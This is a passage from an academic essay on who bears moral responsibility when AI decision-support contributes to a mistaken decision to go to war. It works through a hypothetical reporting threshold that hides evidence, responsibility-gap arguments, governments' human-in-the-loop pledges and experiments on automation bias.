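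Two months later the developer, who doesn't know about the threshold, releases a new version that gives more cautious scores. The integrator installs it without knowing how much the scores have changed and leaves the threshold at 0.7, so more reports fall below it.

### The problem of many hands

If the minister orders a strike based on that brief, and no landing was coming, everyone has an excuse. The developer can say that it documented the score correctly and never advised anyone to hide reports. The integrator can say that he did what the head of analysis asked and had no clearance to read the hidden reports. The head of analysis wanted to shorten the queue and did not intend to make it one-sided. The analyst, her superior and the minister did not know that anything was missing.

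The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He traced it to the number of officials who contribute to a modern state's decisions and the variety of ways in which they do so. He thought the usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility. Placing it all on the person at the top would make a minister answer for a software setting she had never heard of. Placing it on the organisation as a whole would treat the integrator the same as staff who had no part in the decision. Thompson preferred to judge people individually, asking whether each had helped to cause the outcome and had acted freely and knowingly, and then to examine their excuses.

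Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, advises describing a failure more narrowly to identify who is responsible. Perhaps nobody in the ministry is responsible for "the war", but it is much easier to say who was responsible for hiding half the reports without checking what was in them. The integrator chose the number and the head of analysis asked for the cut. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than it looks, because some faults are so common in organisations that a competent official should anticipate them, even without foreseeing the particular case. A filter that removes one sort of evidence more than another is one such fault. Either the integrator or the head of analysis could have arranged for someone with clearance to read twenty of the hidden reports.

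Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and object that philosophers conclude too quickly that individual responsibility must fall short when people act together. The threshold case gives them some support, because the shortfall shrinks once an investigator knows about the threshold setting. Some shortfall remains, because a careless choice about a reading queue is a small fault compared with a war, and Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than all its members together can reasonably answer for.

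An inquiry's wording can also obscure who was responsible. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote that "information was not shared". Reformers could not tell from this who had failed to share it or which post needed to change. An inquiry into the island war could similarly report that "relevant evidence was not displayed" and leave the integrator's job unchanged.

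### What makes integration difficult

Müller and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the technology itself. Commanders make many decisions to use force during a war, so developers have examples to train a system on. Decisions to start a war provide few examples, a shortage that also hampers warning forecasts, and each decision usually concerns a new enemy. The integrator in the example cannot test the 0.7 against earlier landings by the same navy, because there were none. Older programs were easier to explain because they followed rules written by people. The integrator of a system that weighs political context has to understand that context as well as the software.

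The integrator's position also makes it harder to test designs and report faults. Software companies often test a design by showing two versions to large groups of people and comparing the results, but a ministry has only a handful of senior users, who may leave office before the next crisis. These users are also far more powerful than the integrator, who may therefore keep quiet about a fault. They can overrule integrators and dismiss those who work as outside consultants. Müller and colleagues cite the US Congress, which bought Abrams tanks that the army did not want. This shows politicians overriding professional advice, although the army was a customer, not an integrator.

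The user interface can also cause problems. In 2003, Forbus, Kott and Rasch reported on an experiment with planning software for the American military. Users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's richer but more complicated method. An integrator who simplifies the screen to suit users may remove information they need. The head of analysis, for example, would probably prefer a clean list to one with a warning about the hidden reports.

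Too many safeguards can also backfire. Müller and colleagues consider a government that adapts a commercial language model for decisions on force. The integrator might add checks against law and doctrine, monitor changes in the underlying model and require several people to verify its advice independently. A powerful user who finds these safeguards tiresome could turn to the free public version instead. If the model came from abroad and voters would dislike that, the user might even publicly refuse to use the official version while secretly using the public one. Nobody would then have checked the tool that influenced the decision, and the ministry's records would show only that its leaders hardly used the official system.

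### Complexity and the limits of knowledge

An integrator with time, training and good intentions may still be unable to foresee what a system will do. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, explain this from the viewpoint of safety engineering, which normally identifies possible harms before a system goes into use. They imagine a decision-support system built from several groups of models. Some groups monitor sensors for departures from peacetime activity, while others search intelligence, news and official papers for anything unusual. Together these groups produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to another group of models that suggests military strategies.

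The connections between a system's parts create what Assaad and Williams call interactive and nonlinear complexity. An error in one part can spread to others, and its effects may appear far from where it began. In their imagined system, a false alarm would reach the leader twice, as a warning and again as the premise of a recommended strategy. A leader who did not know this might count one error twice, as with the two agencies that shared a model. The threshold case is simpler, but its effect also depended on a score, a setting and an update that different people controlled.

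Software complexity covers the difficulty of understanding how models that learn from data work and of predicting what they will do. Perhaps nobody can explain why the fuel complaint scored 0.55. Assaad and Williams add that a system's purpose and capabilities limit how unpredictable it can be. The sorting program, for example, can misjudge a report but cannot send ships to sea. This limit offers little reassurance here, because the ministry configured the program to hide reports.

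Dynamic complexity here means that AI develops and spreads too quickly and widely for safety rules to keep up. The data also arrive with different delays. A satellite image might be two hours old and a translated message three days old, yet a threat analysis can combine them as if they described the same moment. Integrators need to know these delays to show the age of each item on screen. Otherwise, they may give the leader a picture of a situation that never existed.

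Assaad and Williams want governments to identify and document what the system does and what each person working with it does, and to make sure those people understand it. For the sorting program, such a document might record that the integrator sets the threshold, the head of analysis approves it, and an analyst reads a sample of the hidden reports every week. It would then be much harder to claim that nobody knew about the hidden reports.

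On liability, they support tracing failures through a system's whole life, from design to use. But they also say that if the Petrov incident had ended in a Soviet attack, liability would ultimately have rested with the person who made the final decision. Petrov's superiors would at least have known that their warning came from a machine. The minister in the threshold case also made the final decision, so the same reasoning would ultimately place liability on the person who had the least chance to notice the fault.

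### Whether integrators can answer for their choices

Most of Müller and colleagues' recommendations concern integrators' knowledge and status. They call for compulsory induction training for integrators and for research on integrating AI into decisions on war, a subject universities teach very little about. They want integrators and users to hold organised discussions during setup and for as long as the system runs. They also want minimum standards for integrators' duties, with accountability rules that allied countries could share. They say governments should stop treating integrators' posts as junior technical jobs, and contracts should reflect the posts' importance to safety.

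This extends the three authors' earlier work on developers. *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency* (2024) argues that many developers have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of their own AI, and that small flaws could grow into harmful machine-made decisions. Path dependency means that early choices narrow later ones, so the paper calls for training developers before such choices become hard to reverse. The threshold is an example of path dependency at a later stage. Once analysts have arranged their working day around the shorter queue, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would give them 60 per cent more to read, and the integrator would have to explain why.

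Training would help the integrator see the problem, but he could not do anything about it if the head of analysis refused. Thompson observes that people who know about a defect in an organisation may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. The integrator has some bargaining power, because the ministry cannot install the system properly without him. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators could or should use this to influence decisions on force. Caution is justified because voters can remove a minister but have no say over a technical consultant. An integrator who could decide which evidence reached the cabinet, with nobody able to overrule him, would be a worse problem than one who could be ignored.

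He needs narrower authority. He should be able to delay a change until someone with clearance has checked its effects, and to take an objection past the head of analysis without losing his contract. Assaad and Williams offer part of this. They propose that trained experts review a system's safety before a government uses it. The experts could reject the system, and they would list the events that would require a new review, which could include a changed threshold or a new version of the model. Assaad and Williams also suggest an independent regulator, perhaps drawing on the control of nuclear technology, to make sure that the reviews happen and that people act on them.

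An integrator with such powers could fairly be held responsible for setting the threshold at 0.7 without checking which reports it hid. If he did check and warned the head of analysis in writing that the hidden reports pointed the other way, and she kept the setting, she would be responsible for that choice. If integrators lack these powers, a ministry that paid attention to them only after a disaster might find them convenient to blame.

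## Whether anyone is left to hold responsible

In the threshold case, an investigator who learned about the 0.7 setting would find at least two people with something to answer for: the integrator who chose it and the head of analysis who wanted a shorter queue. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps claim more than that such people are hard to find. They think an investigator could know everything about a case and still find nobody who deserves blame. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

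1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, enough about what they were doing.
2. The AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
3. No human had enough control and enough knowledge.
4. Therefore, no one is responsible.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, when writing about machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary lift decides how it will behave and so can answer for its faults. But a learning machine acts partly on what it has learned from its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, society must either ban such a machine or accept that no one is responsible for its actions.

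Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender. Its programmers can say they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets. The commander who launched it did not choose this target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Much of the later debate has also been about weapons. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) surveys the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), including the various ways philosophers have proposed to close or bridge the gap.

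Sienknecht (2024) extended the argument to decisions on war. She wrote that gaps can arise whether a machine makes a decision or only informs it. However, premise 3 is much easier to defend when the machine makes the decision. If an automated self-defence system starts a war, no human chose that particular attack, much as in Sparrow's example. With a decision-support system, a human orders the war and could have refused. In a later conference abstract, *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), Sienknecht looks for people who can "substitute for the missing human actor". When software only informs the decision, there is a human actor, though she may not have known enough.

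A human who gives the final approval may also have less control than it seems. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), an article about mistakes in targeting, points out that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work in much the same way up to the moment of attack. Both propose targets by matching sensor data to stored profiles, and it is uncertain how much judgement the person approving a target exercises. This doubt applies less to a cabinet considering war, which usually has more time and more sources than a targeting officer, but a false alarm that left only minutes to respond could put leaders in a similar position.

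The conclusion also goes further than Sienknecht's own claim that nobody can attribute a machine's decision to "any one individual". That claim could be true even if ten people each bore some responsibility for the war.

### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Premise 2 is the least disputed, but it still needs support. In *AI and the future of IR* (international relations), Erskine (2024) defines a moral agent as one that can understand what morality requires, reflect on its own reasons and act on them. Her definition doesn't require consciousness or emotion, since she counts most states as moral agents and states have neither. A machine could therefore qualify in principle if it had what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code its makers gave it and to act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire at targets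 without help, but it cannot reconsider whether to fire. Erskine judged in 2024 that no existing machine met her standard, and said people would have to reassess this as the technology developed.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that where an AI agent could cause significant harm, it would be useful for the state and third parties to have ways of holding accountable either the AI itself or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. The hardest cases are those where nobody can identify a human owner. A defence ministry's forecasting program has an owner and people who run it, so the argument gives little reason to hold the program responsible for a war.

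Premise 2 can also count against the rest of the argument. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), if an AI system is not an agent, it cannot have taken control away from the humans who use it. They still have control, though it is less direct than it was with older software. The harm would not have happened if somebody had not decided to press the start button. On this view, the commander in Sparrow's example can deserve blame after all.

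That shows a human set events in motion, but people often start things without being able to foresee the result. It is also hard to say who pressed the button in the island case. The integrator installed the program, the analyst ran it and the prime minister ordered the strike. Her order was the last human decision before the harm, yet she may have known less about the program than anyone else involved.

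### An abundance of responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, does not require the control and knowledge in premise 1. Answerability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct, especially to the people it harmed. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict* moral answerability because it does not require fault.

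In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, people would rightly find this callous. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply even if they already know he was not at fault. A short reply may be enough. Strict liability in law is harsher because it can require a person to pay compensation or accept punishment however careful they were.

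Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the driver owes an answer. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason not to hit anyone, and the next best thing now is to answer to the family. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident did not reflect any judgement the driver made.

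If Kiener is right, AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres with less grip. The software treats a brief gap in fog as a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for it. Adding more people does not reduce what each has to answer for. Someone who contributed less still has an obligation to answer, though it may be weaker or others may have to answer first.

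By this standard, the developer, the integrator, the head of analysis, the analyst and the minister could all be answerable in the threshold case. Kiener excludes people whose contribution would have caused the harm if something else had not caused it first. This exception could matter after a war. Suppose the prime minister had already decided to strike and cited the software's warning only to justify herself. The warning might have persuaded her if she had been undecided, but it did not cause her decision. An inquiry that concentrated on the software's makers would then help her avoid blame.

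Kiener recognises that abundance creates a dilemma. Holding so many people answerable is impractical, but choosing a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Critics could also object that people can be answerable without deserving blame, so there may still be nobody to blame. He replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. The movements of the planets, for example, leave no gap because nobody needs to be responsible for them. If people had a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, he argues, defenders of the gap would have to explain why blame was also needed. He would still allow blame when an inquiry found fault.

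His reply is more convincing for road accidents than for wars. Sienknecht objects specifically to lethal violence that leaves no one "to blame for any wrongdoing". A government that attacks a neighbour on a false warning has deliberately killed people who posed no threat, even if it believed otherwise. The victims' families and government would have reason to demand more than an explanation, including some assurance that leaders who start wars carelessly will suffer for it.

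Hidden uses of AI also cause problems for Kiener's second condition. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. The makers of an office assistant should expect errors in its summaries, but war is not a risk normally associated with summarizing documents. If they had no reason to expect officials to use it for threat assessments, they may have had no obligation to guard against this harm. Fewer people would then be answerable than in Kiener's traffic cases, and those who were might not know they had contributed.

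### When knowledge and control are in different hands

Premise 3 combines two problems that need different remedies, and Thompson noticed both in organisations. One is an epistemic gap, in which a person who could stop a decision does not know that something is wrong with it. The minister in the threshold case is an example. The other is misaligned control, in which a person knows about the fault but cannot correct it, as when the head of analysis has overruled an integrator. Telling the minister about the filter would close her epistemic gap and might help the integrator get his objection heard, but it would not by itself give him any power.

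Some responsibility gaps come from the way a group decides and do not require AI. Suppose three ministers can order a strike only if they answer yes to two questions: is an attack imminent, and is force the only way to stop it?

| Minister | Is an attack imminent? | Is force the only way to stop it? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
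| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ministers vote on each question separately, they will strike, although two of the three think they should not. B can point out that he denied the need for force, and C can point out that she denied the threat. A supported the strike but could not have brought it about alone. Theorists call this a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result that Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 for decisions of this kind. If a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, then one person must be dictating the group's decision. Fragmenting responsibility means, roughly, making different people responsible for different parts of the outcome.

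Real cabinets discuss matters before they decide, and a prime minister can often stop a strike, so the result does not apply to them directly. But it gives a reason not to assume that any gap in responsibility found after an AI-assisted decision must come from the AI. It also suggests that a state can lose an important safeguard by making responsibility perfectly clear. If a president alone decides on war, it is easy to identify who was responsible afterwards, but nobody else could have stopped the decision beforehand.

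### Assigning responsibility instead of discovering it

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) argues that institutions should assign responsibility for the use of autonomous weapons, whereas the debate so far has treated responsibility as a fact about each person's conduct that an investigator tries to discover. The article adapts John Rawls's view that institutions should distribute a society's benefits and burdens according to fair principles. On this political account, a person is responsible when an institution has fairly assigned them responsibility.

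The article gives three reasons for starting with institutions:

- A commander cannot follow an autonomous weapon's calculations quickly enough to step in every time, so placing full responsibility on the commander would be unfair.
- Equipment, training and doctrine influence what soldiers notice and what they think they can do. Judging only the soldiers would ignore the people who made those choices for them.
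- Some of the values at stake belong to a whole political community, including the requirement that only a legitimate authority may take a country to war.

Responsibility can take different forms for different people. A company might compensate the victims, a commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges. The article uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to decide what is fair, in which people choose the rules as if they did not know which position in the system they would occupy. They would reject a rule that put all the blame on young lieutenants, because they might be one, and a rule that excused lieutenants, because they might suffer from a lieutenant's mistakes. According to the article, this would probably spread accountability widely, including to the civilian leaders who decide where and why to go to war.

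Its author, who teaches military ethics, ends with an example from experience. Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy learn that they must prevent atrocities. Defence consultants run computer simulations that influence which weapons the midshipmen will later have, but the simulations include no civilians. The consultants take almost no responsibility for the result, even though their work affects how well an officer can protect civilians.

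In the island case, people behind the veil of ignorance might require the integrator to check what a filter hides, and officials to tell the minister which software contributed to a warning. Anyone who might turn out to be the minister would want both rules. But the political account needs rules that existed before the harm. After a mistaken war, the people assigning responsibility know which post each of them held, and powerful officials can choose rules that protect themselves. The account also leaves part of the original question open, since a person can bear a fair share of the consequences without deserving blame.

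### Leaders who answer for the advice they accept

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, the military writer Lukas Filler argues that commanders cannot escape responsibility by pointing to a machine. He thinks AI creates no accountability gap of its own, and that any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices. Human decisions under pressure have always been opaque, he says, because they depend on memory, fear and incomplete information. He sees no ethical difference between trusting an algorithm without questioning it and ordering fire based on an unverified report. He also argues that commanders should not use a system in a situation where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave.

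Filler compares the leader who relies on AI with a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. She loses her command even though she was not on the bridge. He also warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control, so that blame falls on their subordinates.

The captain's case supports a narrower conclusion than Filler draws. Her removal from command means that she failed in her post, not that she steered the ship into the collision. Lord Carrington took a similar kind of responsibility when he resigned over the Falklands. The captain also knew that someone else was steering while she slept, whereas a minister who has never heard of the software has not delegated to it in the same way.

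Filler's account provides a reply, since he says that leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. By that standard, the minister's fault would be running a department in which nobody had to tell her that a warning came from software. It is more plausible to blame her for that than for trusting a program she did not know about.

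### The state as a moral agent

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises consider only machines and individual humans. Erskine argues that an organisation can also be a moral agent. To qualify, it needs an identity beyond that of its members, a way to make decisions and reflect on them, the means to carry them out, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions. They gather information, commit themselves to policies that some of their officials oppose, and can change their procedures after a failure. An informal coalition of states does not qualify, so responsibility for its war lies with its member states and the individuals involved.

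This is particularly relevant to war, because an individual can order an invasion but needs an organisation to carry it out. A state may also have information that no single official has put together. In the threshold case, the hidden reports were in the ministry's database and the integrator knew the filter's setting. Nobody combined the two, but the ministry had the means to do so, and it could therefore be to blame for its ignorance.

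But blaming the state has limits. A state cannot suffer, and sanctions against it can hurt citizens who had no say in the war. Blaming the state also does not identify which official should have combined the two pieces of information. Erskine says that people remain responsible for their own contributions to a state's action, and does not propose state responsibility as a substitute for individual responsibility.

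Erskine's main concern is what she calls misplaced responsibility, when people assign duties to something that cannot carry them out, or expect the wrong things of an agent that can. In the form she considers most urgent, leaders treat an AI system as if it could be responsible, and so feel less responsible themselves. But the machine cannot take on any responsibility, so all of it remains with the humans and the state. Erskine finds a similar evasion when governments say that "the international community" must act, since no such body can decide or act as a unit. In a more speculative form, people might one day build machines that really are moral agents and wrongly assume that they would share human ethics.

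Erskine argues that sharing responsibility, even among real agents, need not reduce how much each of them bears. This agrees with Kiener's view of Carol and Dan. If five advisers and a program contributed to a minister's mistake, that does not by itself reduce her responsibility for it to a seventh.

Erskine and Sienknecht worked on the same project but appear to disagree about whether responsibility is missing. Erskine holds that it remains with the people and states that use AI, and that the danger is that they will not recognise this. Sienknecht thinks it cannot be attributed to an individual unless institutions create the conditions for that. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a leader can have a clear duty to use force only with good reason even when an investigator cannot say whose failure produced a particular false warning. But if leaders come to believe that AI leaves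 no one responsible, they may take less care, so those who write about a responsibility gap have reason to specify exactly what they think is missing.

### Three situations that look alike

People use "responsibility gap" for situations that can look identical to outsiders but require different responses.

Sometimes no one is culpable. Suppose the ministry tested its sorting program, had someone read a sample of the hidden reports every week and told the prime minister how often its warnings had been wrong. Suppose also that independent sources confirmed the latest warning, and the rival navy did everything it would have done before a real landing. The prime minister acted on the best available estimate, which turned out to be wrong. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with cases like this, in which even a complete account reveals no fault.

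Disclosing that AI contributed to such a decision cannot create a fault where there was none, but it could protect a junior official from becoming a scapegoat, and it would let people in the position of Kiener's lorry driver answer the victims truthfully. It could also change how people judge the next case, because a government that has learned how its program failed will have a weaker excuse if the same thing happens again.

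In other cases someone is culpable, but investigators cannot identify them. Suppose the head of analysis kept the setting after a written warning from the integrator that is now missing from the files. A reliable record could change the inquiry's conclusion by showing what she knew and when. Without one, the inquiry could not tell whether everyone took reasonable care or one person ignored a warning. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log can help investigators identify the head of analysis, but someone must still have the authority to question her.

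No one may have had the relevant duty. The ministry might never have decided who should check the hidden reports, so the developer, the integrator and the analyst could each have done their own job properly while the reports went unchecked. In this case, disclosure is most useful before a crisis. If the ministry had to list the program and name its reviewer, a blank entry would show that no one had been assigned, and the ministry could appoint someone. After a war, the same list could show that the post was vacant, but it would be unfair to treat the integrator as if he had held it. Investigators could still ask who had the authority to create the post and why they did not. That person may be culpable for the omission, even if it was a much smaller wrong than the war.

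### What the minister knew and could have checked

These distinctions matter most for the person who gives the order. Suppose that person is the defence minister, who orders a strike after receiving a false warning that software helped to produce.

If she knew about the software and had staff who could test its warning, she had no good reason not to ask them. Not asking would be like ordering fire on Filler's unverified report. If they checked the warning carefully and found nothing wrong, the mistake might be nobody's fault.

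The minister might instead know about the software but be unable to check it, perhaps because the vendor keeps the model secret or because she has only twenty minutes. She can still decide how much weight to give the warning. In the earlier calculation, a warning raised the probability of an attack from 10 to 31 per cent because the agency was four times as likely to issue one when an attack was coming as when none was. If she doesn't know how often this program raises false alarms, she has no basis for assuming that ratio. If the program warned equally often whether or not an attack was coming, the ratio would be 1 and its warning would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

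A minister who went to war mainly because of such a warning would be culpable for relying on it, even though she did not cause the error. Ignoring it completely could also be wrong. Filler argues that a commander who refuses to use AI may be accepting harm that it could have prevented. The minister could instead put her forces on alert and look for independent evidence, which would usually be less risky than a strike.

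If a defence minister did not know that software had contributed to a warning, her excuse depends partly on whether she had reason to ask. A minister in 2026 should expect that it may have, since American agencies have publicly adopted generative AI. If one question to her staff would have revealed the software, and they had the means to check its output, she shares the blame for not asking. If she asked and an official knowingly gave her a false answer, that official bears most of the blame for her ignorance.

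In the remaining case, she asked, and her staff said in good faith that no AI was involved. Three levels below them, an aide had used an office assistant to combine several reports, and the result described a possible landing as likely. The minister could not check a program that neither she nor her advisers knew about, so she does not deserve blame for that error. This excuses her only for the error. If she ordered the strike without considering diplomacy, she is to blame for that. She also remains answerable in Kiener's sense, because she gave the order and had a duty to guard against a mistaken war.

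The aide's responsibility depends on his instructions and on what he could reasonably have noticed. If the ministry required staff to declare when they used such a program and he did not, he is at fault for hiding its part, and he may also be at fault for failing to compare its summary with the reports. If there was no such rule, investigators should find out who could have made one. That may be the minister herself, who would then be responsible for not making the rule long before the warning arrived.

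## What human approval is worth when the advice comes from AI

Governments often answer worries about responsibility by promising that a human will make the decision. The minister in the island case would fulfill that promise, because she reads the warning and gives the order herself. How well her approval protects against a mistaken war depends on what she can find out about the warning and whether she can realistically reject it.

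### What governments have promised

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and it repeated this in planning guidance in 2024. In September of that year, 61 states supported similar wording in the Blueprint for Action, agreed at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Erskine and Miller, who describe these pledges, point out that the Blueprint is not legally binding.

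The word "informing" extends the American promise from the launch order back to the warnings and assessments behind it. But the promise only requires a person to take part, which an analyst does even by forwarding a machine's warning without checking it. The promise also may not cover the use of AI by allies without nuclear weapons, who may supply some of the warnings. Benjamin Zala, a contributor to Erskine's submission to the UN, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in these allies' early-warning work too. He also suggests limiting what officials use AI-assisted warnings for, and gives priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an incoming attack. If the warning proves false, a ship can reverse an evasive turn, unlike the launch of a ballistic missile, which is irreversible.

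Governments have promised much less about non-nuclear weapons. In November 2023, 51 countries signed an American-led declaration on military AI, but it deals with weapons systems and the law on how to fight. The Seoul document mentions the risk that AI could lower the threshold for conflict, but Erskine and Miller say that governments have rarely negotiated limits on AI in decisions to start a war. A cabinet could launch a conventional first strike on an AI program's advice, without asking any questions about it, and break none of the nuclear pledges.

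A government could also keep its promise fully and gain little from it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". Rules that add a person at the end of a process often ignore how working with a machine changes that person's behaviour. They also draw attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation.

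In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a hostile missile, and the soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Although the decision to fire was theirs, they had little chance to discover the mistake. A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

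### Deference and distrust in experiments

Automation bias would make an approver too willing to accept a machine's advice. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Bode notes that automation bias grows stronger under pressure and stress, so we might expect it in a crisis. Recent experiments on national security tasks have had more mixed results.

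In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice, so the researchers could see who actually deferred to it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew most.

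The result suggests that a short introductory course could make a minister defer to AI more than she did before. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds rather than training anyone. The participants were also members of the public doing a tactical task with no lives at stake.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the summary of a more realistic study that produced a different result. Researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of aversion to the system's advice, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. When the researchers added features that explained the system's recommendations, aversion fell and participants evaluated the advice more thoughtfully.

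This is good evidence that soldiers do not always obey a machine. However, it comes from targeting, and the participants knew they were dealing with an AI system. A minister who does not know that her advice came from AI would have no reason to be similarly cautious.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closest to studying the people who advise on war. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the American military will draw future generals and admirals. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine descriptions of a military AI system on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it, so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of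 each feature separately.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Systems with the highest precision scored 0.70 on average, and those with the lowest precision in the survey scored 0.59. On the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint, those averages are about 3.8 and 3.4. Officers trusted AI for collecting intelligence more than AI for carrying out strikes, by 0.07 on the converted scale. They also preferred systems that left humans some control and systems under international regulation.

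Lushenko thinks this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. It does show that officers distinguish between systems when a survey describes the differences. But he measured self-reported trust, and an officer who gives a cautious rating in a classroom might still accept a warning in the middle of the night. Lushenko himself allows that what users call trust may be overreliance on AI. He also suggests that international regulation may appeal to officers partly because it would spread accountability for civilian deaths. If he is right, a safeguard could make officers more comfortable with a system by making them feel less answerable for it.

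The survey asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Despite the article's title, it did not ask them to consider whether to start a war. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI in similar ways at every level of war. This is plausible for a feature such as accuracy, but an officer who trusts AI to collect intelligence during a war might not trust it in peacetime to predict an attack.

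These average scores are only a little above the midpoint, so they can be described in different ways. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members "question the merits" of working in teams with AI, while his contribution to Erskine's submission a year later said that soldiers "generally trust" it. The survey is also three years old, and American officers have had much more practice with generative AI since the Pentagon gave its staff GenAI.mil.

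The first two of these experiments are about recognising or attacking targets, and the third is about attitudes. None asked anyone to decide whether to go to war. The results give reason to expect that people will sometimes defer to AI too much and sometimes distrust it too much, depending on what they know about the system and what they can see of the consequences.

### When approval makes no difference

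An approver can be deferential or suspicious and still fail to filter out bad advice. Suppose the defence ministry runs 100 exercises in which a program recommends a strike. The designers make 80 of the recommendations sound and base the other 20 on a planted error. Three ministers take the test:

| Minister | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are mistaken |
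|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 20% |
| Suspicious | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Discerning | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | About 8% |

If the program's advice were followed without approval, 20 per cent of the strikes would be mistaken. The deferential and suspicious ministers both leave that share unchanged, because only the discerning minister can tell good advice from bad. The suspicious minister prevents ten mistaken strikes, which is valuable because a war begun by mistake is usually worse than a delay. But tossing a coin would prevent as many, and she also turns down forty strikes that the state had good reason to carry out.

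An experiment can show whether people's approval of a machine's advice is worth anything only if it records separately how often they accept correct and incorrect advice. The same applies to the Israeli finding about explanations. Lower aversion is an improvement if soldiers accept more of the good recommendations, but a persuasive explanation could also lead them to accept more of the bad ones. A ministry would learn more by running exercises like these on its own leaders than by asking them how much they trust the system.

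### How deference builds up in an organisation

In a ministry, several people approve a warning before it reaches the minister, but this adds protection only if more than one of them checks it. Suppose anyone who checks a false warning has an even chance of noticing that it is false. If an analyst, her superior and a senior adviser all check it independently, the chance that it gets past them is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If the superior and the adviser assume that the analyst has checked it, and don't check it themselves, the chance is one in two. The minister sees three approvals in both cases, so she may think three people checked the warning when only one did.

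Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis use the term "institutional automation bias" for deference that builds up in an organisation and becomes part of how it works. Nobody in the example needs to trust the machine much. The superior trusts his analyst, the adviser trusts them both, and the department can meet its deadlines only if this trust continues. A new employee who insisted on reading the original reports would seem slow.

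The software may also affect what staff think to ask. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, argues that systems which rank their outputs by confidence and relevance will push unlikely but very serious possibilities down the list. They remain in the system, but commanders don't see them. The filter in the threshold case treated evidence against a landing in a similar way.

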